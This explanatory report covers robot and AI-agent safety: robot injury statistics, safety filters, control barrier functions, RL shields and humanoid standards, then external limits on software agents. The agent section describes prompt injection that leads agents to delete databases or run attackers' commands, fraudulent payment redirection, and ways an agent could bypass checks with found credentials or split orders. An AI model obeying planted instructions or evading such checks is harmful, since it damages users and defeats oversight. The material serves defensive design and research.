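*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, published in 2023 by Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is the most complete count of deaths. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for keywords related to robots and found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. Roughly four-fifths involved stationary robots, and in most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. The true number may be higher, because a keyword search misses any case whose description doesn't mention a robot.

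*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Nathan Sanders and colleagues (2024), identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. It used the reports that employers must send to OSHA when a worker loses an eye, suffers an amputation or needs inpatient hospital treatment. Of these accidents, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mostly to the legs and feet. The reports don't cover states that run their own workplace safety programmes, so this too is an undercount.

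Both studies mainly distinguish stationary robots from mobile ones, not fenced robots from collaborative applications. Most of the deaths probably involved conventional robots. Universal Robots dates its start in human–robot collaboration to 2008, when 16 of the 26 years Layne studied had already passed. The link to maintenance also fits fenced cells, where people are most exposed when they go inside for cleaning or repairs.

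The severe-injury reports are also a poor test of the contact limits, because the limits concern pain and slight injuries. The reports could omit bruises from a robot arm even if they happened to a worker every week.

European figures are harder to use, and the EU's system for reporting machine accidents may never produce a count of robot injuries. Member states had to submit accident data by July 2025, and must do so every five years after that, for the types of machine on the regulation's special lists. Those lists include circular saws, presses and vehicle lifts but not industrial robots as such. A member state has to report on an unlisted type only if it is concerned that the type is missing from them. Records for AI safety components could eventually be better, because the requirements the Commission must carry over from the AI Act include monitoring after sale and reporting serious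 incidents.

### Why the counts do not give a risk

To compare the danger of two kinds of robot, a researcher needs to know how long people spend within reach of each. Suppose 100,000 collaborative arms each run for 2,000 hours in a year and together cause 20 severe injuries. That is one injury per 10 million hours of operation. But if people are within reach for only 5% of that time, it is one per 500,000 hours of exposure, a rate 20 times higher.

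Injury counts are also hard to interpret for fenced robots. A fence keeps people away for most of the day, so a fenced cell may cause few injuries even if it is very dangerous to enter. A lower injury count for collaborative arms would not show that force limits work better than fences, since the arms may also be fewer, lighter or further from people. Universal Robots cites more than 100,000 arms sold as evidence of its experience with people and robots working together, but sales figures don't measure how many of those arms work near people or how often they hurt someone.

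The available data therefore cannot show whether replacing a fence with speed and force limits makes a worker more or less likely to be injured. They do support giving protection during maintenance and repair as much attention as protection during normal production.

### The cost in production time

Moving slowly near people lengthens the robot's cycle. Suppose the arm at the bench covers the last 600 millimetres at 150 millimetres per second instead of 250, because the lower speed allows for the tolerance in both directions. The approach then takes 4.0 seconds instead of 2.4, ignoring acceleration, which adds 8% to a cycle that would otherwise last 20 seconds.

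Measured effects can be larger. In Bricher and Müller's screw-tightening experiment, the arm that always moved at the lowest permitted speed would complete 23% fewer jobs an hour than the one that slowed only when a scanner detected someone. The experiment did not include a fenced robot at full speed, so it shows the benefit of adding a scanner but doesn't measure all the output lost by removing a fence. A fair comparison with a fenced cell would also count the time people spend opening the gate, waiting for the robot to stop and restarting it.

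A factory that runs 40 hours a week and changes its product every week would lose 13% of its production time if validating each change took the 5.2 hours of force measurements that Kirschner and colleagues estimate. With one change a year, it would lose less than 0.3%.

### How often people and robots share a task

According to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, collaborative arms made up about a tenth of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023. That figure counts arms by type, regardless of how they are used.

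Joseph Michaelis and colleagues interviewed nine manufacturing experts for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020), and the experts described most applications as involving little interaction, such as pressing a button to start or stop the arm. Nine interviews are too few to estimate the share of such applications, and practice may have changed since then, but the finding is a reason not to assume that every unfenced arm shares a task with a worker.

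It also affects how to read any future injury statistics for these arms. If most of them work beside people rather than with them, a low injury rate would mainly reflect how rarely anyone is within reach. It would be weak evidence about the risk at a bench where the arm hands a worker a bracket several hundred times a day.

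## AI-driven robots working inside fixed limits

The integrator at the bench could list the arm's movements because the task program repeats them. Suppose the factory replaces that program with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and a natural-language instruction into motor commands. A worker can ask for a bracket, and the arm will find one even if someone has moved the tray. The arm's path depends on where the tray is, how the brackets lie and how the worker phrased the request, so the integrator can't know it when validating the application.

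Such models already control more than single arms. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that lets a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. A smaller version can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

### Which guarantees survive

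The limits on speed, force and space still hold when a neural network commands the arm, because the safety controller uses no information about the task program. A setting of 200 millimetres per second limits the arm's speed just as it did after the technician's edits. DGUV's rule is to measure contact at the highest speed the safety functions permit, so a measurement at the steel post stays valid whatever software commands the arm, as long as the arm strikes in the same pose and with the same tool.

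Showing that the limits are low enough is harder. With a fixed program, the integrator could pick out the few places where the arm might trap a hand, but an arm controlled by a VLA might trap one against any hard surface it can reach. Kirschner and colleagues estimated 5.2 hours for testing three contact points and two body parts, so testing 30 points would take about 52 hours and might still miss the worst place. The alternative is to assume that clamping can happen anywhere, which cut the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.30 metres per second in the earlier calculation for the bench.

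The tool and workpiece are also less predictable. A task program always grips the bracket the same way, but a VLA may grip it by the other end, leaving a corner sticking out where the integrator defined no tool point. It may also pick up a screwdriver left on the bench. The force setting of 115 newtons still applies, but through a tip of 0.2 square centimetres it produces a pressure of 575 newtons per square centimetre, three times the clamping limit for the back of the hand. An unexpectedly heavy object would also make the arm take longer to stop than the safety controller calculates from its payload setting.

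The range of foreseeable uses becomes much wider when people can instruct a robot in ordinary language. A worker might ask the arm to hold a part while they drill it, a use nobody considered in the risk assessment. The integrator can narrow the range by limiting requests to a fixed menu, keeping hand tools in a closed drawer, or fitting a gripper that holds only brackets. Each measure removes some of the flexibility the factory wanted when it bought the AI model.

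### An unrated layer above the rated one

A technician can tune a fixed program so that it never triggers the safety controller, but a VLA will sometimes command a movement that exceeds the speed limit and stops the arm. If this happens once every 20 cycles, with each cycle taking 20 seconds and each stop adding 30, production takes 7.5% longer. Someone also has to restart the arm about eight times an hour, which would give them a good reason to ask for a higher limit.

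Engineers therefore put another layer of software between the model and the motors. In the typical arrangement described in the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a planner that understands language and images selects from a set of certified skills, and low-level software keeps forces and movements within bounds during execution. This software can be a safety filter, which checks each command and corrects it if necessary. According to *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a filter can work with any controller and interferes as little as possible.

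At the bench, the safety setting is 200 millimetres per second, but because of its tolerance the safety controller might react at 150. The integrator could add a filter that caps every command at 150. If the model commands 400, the filter passes on 150 and the arm keeps working. If the filter crashes and lets the 400 through, the rated safety controller stops the arm, which interrupts production but still protects the worker.

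This holds only if the risk assessment gives the filter no credit, as with the back-off movement after a collision. According to the survey, the low-level software can "guarantee" that a robot respects its constraints. That is a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, which is different from a Performance Level.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding complicated software with something simpler is much older than VLA models. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade the software of a running system without risking an accident. It has three parts:

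- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can verify
- decision logic that switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. The plane's normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used the older, well-tried control laws of the Boeing 747.

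The decision logic has to switch to the simple controller early enough for it to stop the arm. With the reaction time and deceleration assumed earlier for the bench, an arm moving at one metre per second needs 200 millimetres to stop. If the logic waits until the arm is 150 millimetres from a boundary, the simple controller can't stop it before it crosses. Engineers therefore have to calculate in advance which states are recoverable, and the calculation can be no more accurate than their model of the arm.

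For a robot arm, the simple controller only has to brake, because the arm can then stay stopped for as long as necessary. In this sense, the safety controller at the bench is already a form of Simplex, with the VLA as the complex controller.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex takes control away from the complex controller completely. A control barrier function lets a filter correct a command gradually instead. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

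dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The inequality lets h shrink quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and not at all when h is zero. A robot that starts on the safe side and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays there.

If the tool moves straight towards a safety plane at speed v, its distance h from the plane shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v and the inequality becomes v ≤ γh. The table uses γ = 2 per second and assumes that the VLA always commands a speed of 400 millimetres per second.

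| Distance from the plane | Highest permitted speed | Speed the filter passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mm | 1,000 mm/s | 400 mm/s |
| 200 mm | 400 mm/s | 400 mm/s |
| 100 mm | 200 mm/s | 200 mm/s |
| 10 mm | 20 mm/s | 20 mm/s |

The filter changes nothing until the tool is 200 millimetres away. After that, the tool slows smoothly and never quite reaches the plane.

The result holds only if the arm can carry out the corrected command. With γ = 20, the filter would let the arm approach the plane at one metre per second when only 50 millimetres away. The arm would then have to brake at 20 metres per second squared to keep satisfying the inequality. If it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs at least 100 millimetres to stop and crosses the plane.

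When a person walks towards the robot, h shrinks even if the arm stands still. If the person approaches at speed v_h, the arm's speed towards them, v, must satisfy v ≤ γh − v_h. With γ = 2 and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the permitted speed falls to zero at a distance of 0.8 metres. At shorter distances, the arm has to back away, and if it can't do so fast enough, no available command satisfies the inequality.

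### The June 2026 study on a UR10e

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to speed and separation monitoring (SSM) to reduce needless stops.

Five hundred times a second, the controller predicts how close the person and the arm would come if the arm began emergency braking now and the person kept accelerating or slowing at the present rate. The barrier function, h, is this predicted distance minus a minimum of 0.25 metres, and it must stay positive. The controller calculates h for pairs of points on the arm and the person's body. A depth camera tracks the body as 18 key points.

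The study compared three controllers:

- **The baseline** follows the conventional SSM rule. It keeps the arm exactly on its path and only changes its speed, on the assumption that the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. With the study's parameters, the rule allows about 0.56 metres per second at a distance of one metre and requires a standstill at 0.49 metres.
- **Method I** is a filter that follows the desired motion as closely as the barrier allows. It can swerve away from the person, and nothing restricts how far.
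- **Method II** can also slow the arm's progress along the path, and it confines the arm to a "tube" around that path.

All three ran the same pick-and-place job in simulation for 15,000 seconds, with the same recording of a person's movements.

| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Average time per lap | 366 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
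| Mean path error, simulation | Cannot leave the path | 38.4 mm | 14.3 mm |
| Mean path error, real arm | Cannot leave the path | 23.2 mm | 11.3 mm |

The 63% reduction in path error that Parma and colleagues report compares Method II with Method I in simulation. On the real arm, the reduction was about 51%. Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints, and the arm can't pick up a bracket if it misses the tray. When laps are weighted by the share of waypoints reached, Method II performs better, with the equivalent of 733 full laps against 625.

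An arm that swerves off its path to avoid a worker may hit the steel post or trap someone else's hand against it. Parma and colleagues added the tube for this reason, and because unexpected movements can confuse the person nearby.

Parma and colleagues conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but their live tests showed a limit to that guarantee, because h became negative when the person moved quickly towards the arm. Sometimes the arm was still moving towards the person at that moment, braking but unable to reverse immediately. They suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for errors in estimating the person's movement. The present minimum of 0.25 metres is small compared with the 0.95 metres for reach and uncertainty in the SSM example at the bench.

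The software also failed to find a solution within its 2-millisecond limit in 0.0004% of cycles, which is about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. The controller then repeats its previous command, which is probably harmless for a single cycle. But to reach Performance Level d, someone would have to show that these failures almost never happen while a person is close to the arm.

A factory could use Method II as the unrated layer, but the time saved would depend on the rated layer beneath it. If a safety-rated scanner enforces the conventional distance, it will stop the arm in many of the situations that held the baseline to 41 laps. Power and force limiting (PFL) would work better. The filter would usually keep the arm away from the worker, and the rated limits would keep contact tolerable when the filter failed. However, the arm would always have to stay below its contact speed,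 which would lose some of the time saved. The remaining option is to give the person-tracking itself a safety rating. Parma and colleagues say that certified tracking systems have begun to reach the market since a technical specification for vision-based protective devices was published in 2022.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results. The model will try dangerous actions as it learns, so protection has to work during training as well as afterwards. Researchers use the term "shield" for a component that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

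Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich built a safety shield for robot arms in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). Before the arm carries out an action, the shield calculates everywhere the arm could be during that action and a full stop after it, and everywhere a person could get to in the same time. If the arm would come to rest before the person could reach it, the shield approves the action and stores the stopping manoeuvre. Otherwise, the arm carries out the stopping manoeuvre stored one step earlier.

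The proof starts with an arm at rest, which is safe. At every later step, the arm has either a newly checked plan or the previous one, which still ends in a safe stop. This holds whatever the model has learned, so an untrained model is as safe as a trained one. The proof depends on correct measurements of the person's position and an upper limit on how fast people move. It doesn't rule out a person walking into an arm that has already stopped.

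In simulations with recorded human movements, the shield also improved learning, because collisions no longer ended training runs early. Frequent interventions can still make the robot brake abruptly. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Thumm, Pelat and Althoff therefore changed risky actions before an emergency manoeuvre became necessary. Their combined method had no safety violations and needed few emergency interventions. These results support the logic of the shield, but a simulation can't test whether a real camera would have detected the person.

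### How the makers of robot models divide the work

Google DeepMind's documents similarly separate a model's judgement from low-level limits. The technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) states that VLA models need to work with "safety-critical lower-level controllers", depending on the hardware and the surroundings. It distinguishes traditional robot safety from the safety of the actions the model selects. It traces the former to the ISO standards and to research on collision avoidance and force control.

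*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the second kind "semantic action safety", which covers the countless common-sense rules of working around people. The company tests it with its ASIMOV benchmark, based partly on real injury records. A safety controller can't apply such rules. It can limit the arm to 200 millimetres per second, but it can't determine that a bracket fresh from the furnace is too hot to hand over. Some common-sense rules can be turned into geometry. For example, "keep liquids away from electronics" can become a forbidden region above a computer. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* notes that research on safe control has rarely dealt with this conversion.

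The 2026 models add a planning level. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a planning model talks to people, breaks a job into steps and hands motor control to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. A new benchmark tests, among other things, whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that the planning model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

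Parada calls bringing a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", but the standards also require that stop to have a stated reliability. On its page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind says its models' detection of people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes the user responsible for using the models and equipment safely. An integrator should therefore use this detection, like the filter at the bench, to avoid triggering the safety-rated layer.

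Timing is one reason for caution. Hansen and Xu report that the planner's estimate of when a critical event occurred in a video was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Detecting a person is a different task and may well be faster. But if a stop came that late, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would have covered another 1.5 metres.

Newer models will narrow some of these gaps. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November release as more dexterous, reliable and safe. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, whose company makes humanoids, describes the remaining difficulty as the difference between a machine that is clever on average and one that is "safe in the worst case". A better benchmark score reflects better average performance, whereas a Performance Level limits how often the protection may fail.

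### Robots that fall when they stop

All these arrangements assume that the robot can enter a safe state when the AI layer fails. If an arm loses power, its brakes can hold it in place, but a two-legged robot may fall because it has to adjust its balance constantly to stay upright.

If a 70-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 480 joules. The arm at the bench, with an effective mass of 12 kilograms and a speed of 250 millimetres per second, carries less than 0.4 joules. The kind of stop that protects a worker from the arm could therefore be more dangerous than a humanoid's normal movement if it makes the humanoid fall.

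The American company Agility Robotics makes a humanoid robot called Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication between the two failed, the robot fell. The next version carried its own safety controller, which could intervene if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. It also had a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the power on until the robot can stop without falling over.

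Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at Performance Level d. That rating gives confidence in the stop command and the later removal of power, but in between the robot must still balance, which takes complex software. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* reports that a learned model controls Digit's movement. Unless the balancing software is separately rated, a rated stop may depend on an unrated model to keep the robot upright until power is removed. Agility Robotics did not consider these measures sufficient to protect people nearby and kept the robots behind barriers.

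In September 2026 the company presented Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and can move out of the way, stop or sit down. Sitting makes sense as a safe state because a seated robot is low and should stay stable without power. However, the controller that Simplex expects to be simple now has a complex task, since it must get a moving, perhaps loaded, robot into a seated position from any point in its stride.

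Sitting down also takes time. If it took two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres before the robot was at rest, and the protective distance would have to include all of that. The decision logic is also harder than for an arm, whose safety controller never has to select between dodging and stopping, because the right response depends on where the person is and what the robot is carrying.

Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, so a learned model is now part of the protection. Agility Robotics runs the detection on a safety-oriented computer from NVIDIA. The company says that makers should measure how often such models fail, detect the failures, and keep monitoring performance after deployment. It is also helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the use of AI in safety functions.

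Experience so far is too limited to settle the matter. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours in total. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, this would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours, which corresponds to Performance Level a, the lowest grade. Earlier Digit robots also had to work behind barriers, so their hours are little evidence of how well the new model detects people without barriers. The article also describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

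### A standard for robots that balance

The engineering association IEEE (2025) found in a report on humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industry.

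The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. Like ISO 10218, the standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or shop.

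The text is at the committee draft stage, so the committee's members are reviewing it and its requirements may still change. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. In the United States, a technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, is also in preparation.

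Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide for the French Robot Magazine that examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published yet. The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so for about a year and a half manufacturers will have to meet its requirements without a finished standard for balancing robots. They can still use the general standards on risk assessment and control systems, but those do not specify how a robot should stop without falling on someone.

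*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with much less work on standards and cybersecurity. Integrators may have to wait longest for a standard, because ISO 25785-1 covers only the robot, and ISO plans to develop a separate second part on integrating such robots into working applications.

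## Externally enforced limits for software agents

A software agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Suppose the factory with the bracket bench uses one to buy supplies. The manager tells it to keep brackets in stock and pay the invoices, and the agent reads emails, checks stock levels and sends payments. Each action is a tool call, a structured request such as "pay this account this amount". A separate program can check the request before the action happens, much as a shield checks a learning robot's actions.

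Software agents need externally enforced limits because they make mistakes and outsiders can mislead them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang et al., 2026), a paper mainly from Google, lists cases in which agents emptied inboxes, deleted live databases and ran attackers' commands.

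The factory could write "never pay more than €2,000" into the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. The instruction may guide the model but doesn't guarantee compliance, so the paper recommends a hard mechanism wherever one is available.

### One tool call

Suppose the agent finds an invoice for €1,800 and decides to pay it. With external enforcement, the call goes through these steps:

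1. The agent proposes the payment. It doesn't have the bank password, so it can't pay directly.
2. A program outside the model intercepts the call and finds the rules that apply to payments. The agent cannot edit these rules.
3. The program compares the account and the amount with the rules, and with its own record of earlier payments.
4. The payment runs, is refused or waits for a person.
5. After a refusal, the program tells the agent the reason, so the agent can try another way of doing its job.

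The program also needs reliable facts. An agent's statement that the manager has approved a payment is not evidence of approval. The system in *NOMOS* (2026) therefore accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. A tool result can still be wrong, for example if an invoice is forged.

Approvals need protection too. If the manager approves €2,400 for a steel supplier, a poorly designed system might let the agent use that approval twice, or for another payment. *SecureClaw* (2026) prevents this by tying each approval to one exact request. Just before the action runs, it checks that the request is unchanged and that the approval is recent and unused.

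### A purchasing agent with three limits

The factory gives its agent a list of approved suppliers, a cap of €2,000 per payment and a cap of €5,000 per day. The enforcement program applies them in this order:

- If the account isn't on the list, it refuses the payment.
- If the payment would take the day's total above €5,000, it refuses the payment.
- If the amount is above €2,000, it holds the payment until the manager decides.
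- Otherwise, it makes the payment.

One day's proposals might go as follows:

| Proposed payment | Paid so far that day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €1,800 to the bracket supplier | €0 | Runs |
| €1,900 to an unknown account | €1,800 | Refused, because the account isn't on the list |
| €2,400 to the steel supplier | €1,800 | Waits, then runs when the manager approves it |
| €900 to the bracket supplier | €4,200 | Refused, because the total would be €5,100 |

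The agent proposed the second payment after a fraudster posing as the bracket supplier emailed to say that its bank details had changed. Both caps would have allowed the payment, but the supplier list blocked it. The list could do this only if it included account numbers, since the fraudster used the supplier's real name.

The next day, the agent misreads the stock list and spends €1,900 on brackets of the wrong length. The payment goes through because the supplier is approved and the amount is below both caps. The rules don't specify which brackets the factory needs. They limit the loss to €5,000 a day, but if nobody noticed for 20 working days, the factory could spend €100,000 on useless parts.

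The caps also have to work together, because the agent could split a €3,800 order into two payments of €1,900, neither of which would need the manager's approval. Only the daily cap limits such splitting. The program must also reserve each amount against the daily cap as soon as it accepts a payment. Otherwise, if the day's total is €4,000 and the program checks two €900 payments at the same moment, it calculates a new total of €4,900 for each, when together they bring the total to €5,800.

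### Credentials, networks and sandboxes

These limits protect the factory only if the agent has no other way to pay. If it found the bank password in a file, it could log in to the bank's website and avoid the check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap, in which a checking program placed between an agent and its external tools cannot control tools built into the agent.

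Scoped credentials reduce this risk. A credential is a password or digital key, and a scoped one permits only certain actions. The agent's key might let it read invoices, while only the enforcement program has a key that can make payments. A network allowlist also limits which servers the agent's computer may contact. If the bank isn't on the list, a stolen bank password can't be used from that computer. The list controls only the destination, so an agent allowed to contact the email server could still email confidential prices to a competitor. A rate cap, such as 20 emails an hour, would limit how many emails it could send before someone noticed.

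An operating-system sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to the agent's software. It is particularly useful when a tool can do many different things. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the effect of a payment call is clear from its arguments, the recipient and the amount, so a rule can check them. A tool that runs any Python code is much harder to judge in advance. A sandbox blocks forbidden operations as the code attempts them, so it doesn't need to predict what the code will do.

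Sandboxes can be crude enough to stop legitimate work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the examples of forbidding all external email and blocking all access to sensitive files. *ActPlane* (2026) makes the operating system's restrictions programmable. With 32 rules active, it added 1.9% to the time to replay an agent's recorded work and 6.5% to the time to build the Linux kernel, a much more demanding job. No rule was triggered in these tests, so the figures exclude the time an agent would need to recover from a refusal.

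Companies can already write permissions in languages such as Cedar and those that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer for their cloud services. Shi and colleagues consider these languages poorly suited to agents because the right permissions change with the task. For example, an agent has reason to send money when it is paying invoices but not when it is summarising emails.

### Rules that people write in advance

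Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a simple language for rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions to check, and a response. In this format, the factory's cap per payment could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_large_payment
trigger Pay
check amount_over_2000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Here the response is to ask a person. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider its plan.

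To test the language, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 risk categories. The agent refused many of them but tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, none of the 58 programs took the risky action requested, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, run because they were harmless.

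In a second test, an agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, but it carried out none once the rules were applied. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent. Waiting for a person would take much longer.

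The researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar risks. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules instead, its rules caught 87% of the risky code in cases the model hadn't been shown. Some of its rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, including one that banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant.

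*ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a rule can always give the same answer and still be wrong. The purchasing agent's rules, for example, will pass the wrong brackets every time. But because the rules are fixed, someone who discovers the error can correct it and test the correction.

### Rules for each task

Progent uses a new policy for each task. The policy's rules allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, for example "allow payments to this account if the amount is at most €1,800". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. An AI model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any emails or web pages that might contain an attack.

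The policy may have to change as the agent learns more, and by then an attacker's text could influence the model that writes it. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change passes this test if every call the new policy allows was already allowed. Lowering the €1,800 limit to €1,500 passes, but adding a new account does not and needs approval. A person can decide on each request, or a setting can accept or reject all of them.

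Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, email and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), task success fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack, because fewer agents were diverted from their work.

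In that test, Progent automatically approved every policy expansion, so the result did not depend on the solver's check. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the review seems manageable, though a busy reviewer might still approve a bad request.

Sapien, the system Tiffany and colleagues built, also takes account of the agent's earlier actions, because its policies describe permitted sequences of calls. For the factory, a policy could require the agent to read the invoice list first, then pay only listed suppliers and only the exact amounts on their invoices. This would stop payment of an invented amount, which the caps alone might allow.

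Tiffany and colleagues also used a stricter test, which assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. In an ordinary test, an attack can fail because the agent ignores the planted instruction, which makes the policy look more effective than it is. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, and compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

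| | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks ruled out, AgentDojo | 0% | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks ruled out, Toolathlon | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover four AI models, and the Toolathlon figures come from one model on the full set of tasks. Sapien's advantage is larger on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs, so a list of tools can't exclude those attacks.

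With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. On Toolathlon, the success rate was within 4% of the rate without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data, as when a policy specified "London Luxury Hotel" but the database contained "London Luxury". Writing the policy accounted for most of the added time and took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. Checking a call against the fixed conditions took less than a millisecond.

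Limits can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks raised task success where they stopped the agent from making wrong database changes that it couldn't undo.

More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent summarises interview feedback, and the attacker wants to turn a rejection into a "strong hire". The agent has to write the summary file to do its task, so a rule about tools and file names can't distinguish an accurate summary from a false one.

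### Checks by another AI model

A second AI model could read the summary and compare it with the feedback. It might also detect that the factory is ordering the wrong brackets. However, this kind of check is slower than fixed rules. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that checking took 0.6 seconds per tool call, or about 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, which was 7% of the total time. The delay depends heavily on how much the checking model has to read. *NOMOS* tested a design in which the checker reads the whole conversation before every call that changes something, which increased the running time by 74%. The fixed checks in *NOMOS* took microseconds.

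It is also harder to know how much protection a second model adds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that we can multiply the failure rates of two safeguards only if the failures are independent. Suppose the purchasing agent makes a harmful proposal once in 100 orders, and the checker misses one harmful proposal in 20. If the checker's misses are independent of the agent's errors, a harmful order gets through once in 2,000 orders. But if the misleading invoice behind the agent's error causes the checker to miss the harmful proposal half the time, one gets through in every 200. Two models with similar training may well share such weaknesses, just as two copies of a camera network can miss the same crouching worker.

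Sapien limits the damage from a fooled AI judge by letting judges only narrow what a policy allows. If an attacker fools the judge that checks a summary, the agent still can't send the summary to a different address, because a fixed rule controls the recipient. In the factory, a second model could likewise hold a suspicious bracket order for the manager, but it should not be able to approve a payment above the cap.

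Using a model to write the policy carries a similar risk. In Sapien's tests, the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent. Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer prevents an attacker from influencing it, but the policy writer and the agent could still misunderstand the manager's request in the same way.

### Planning before reading

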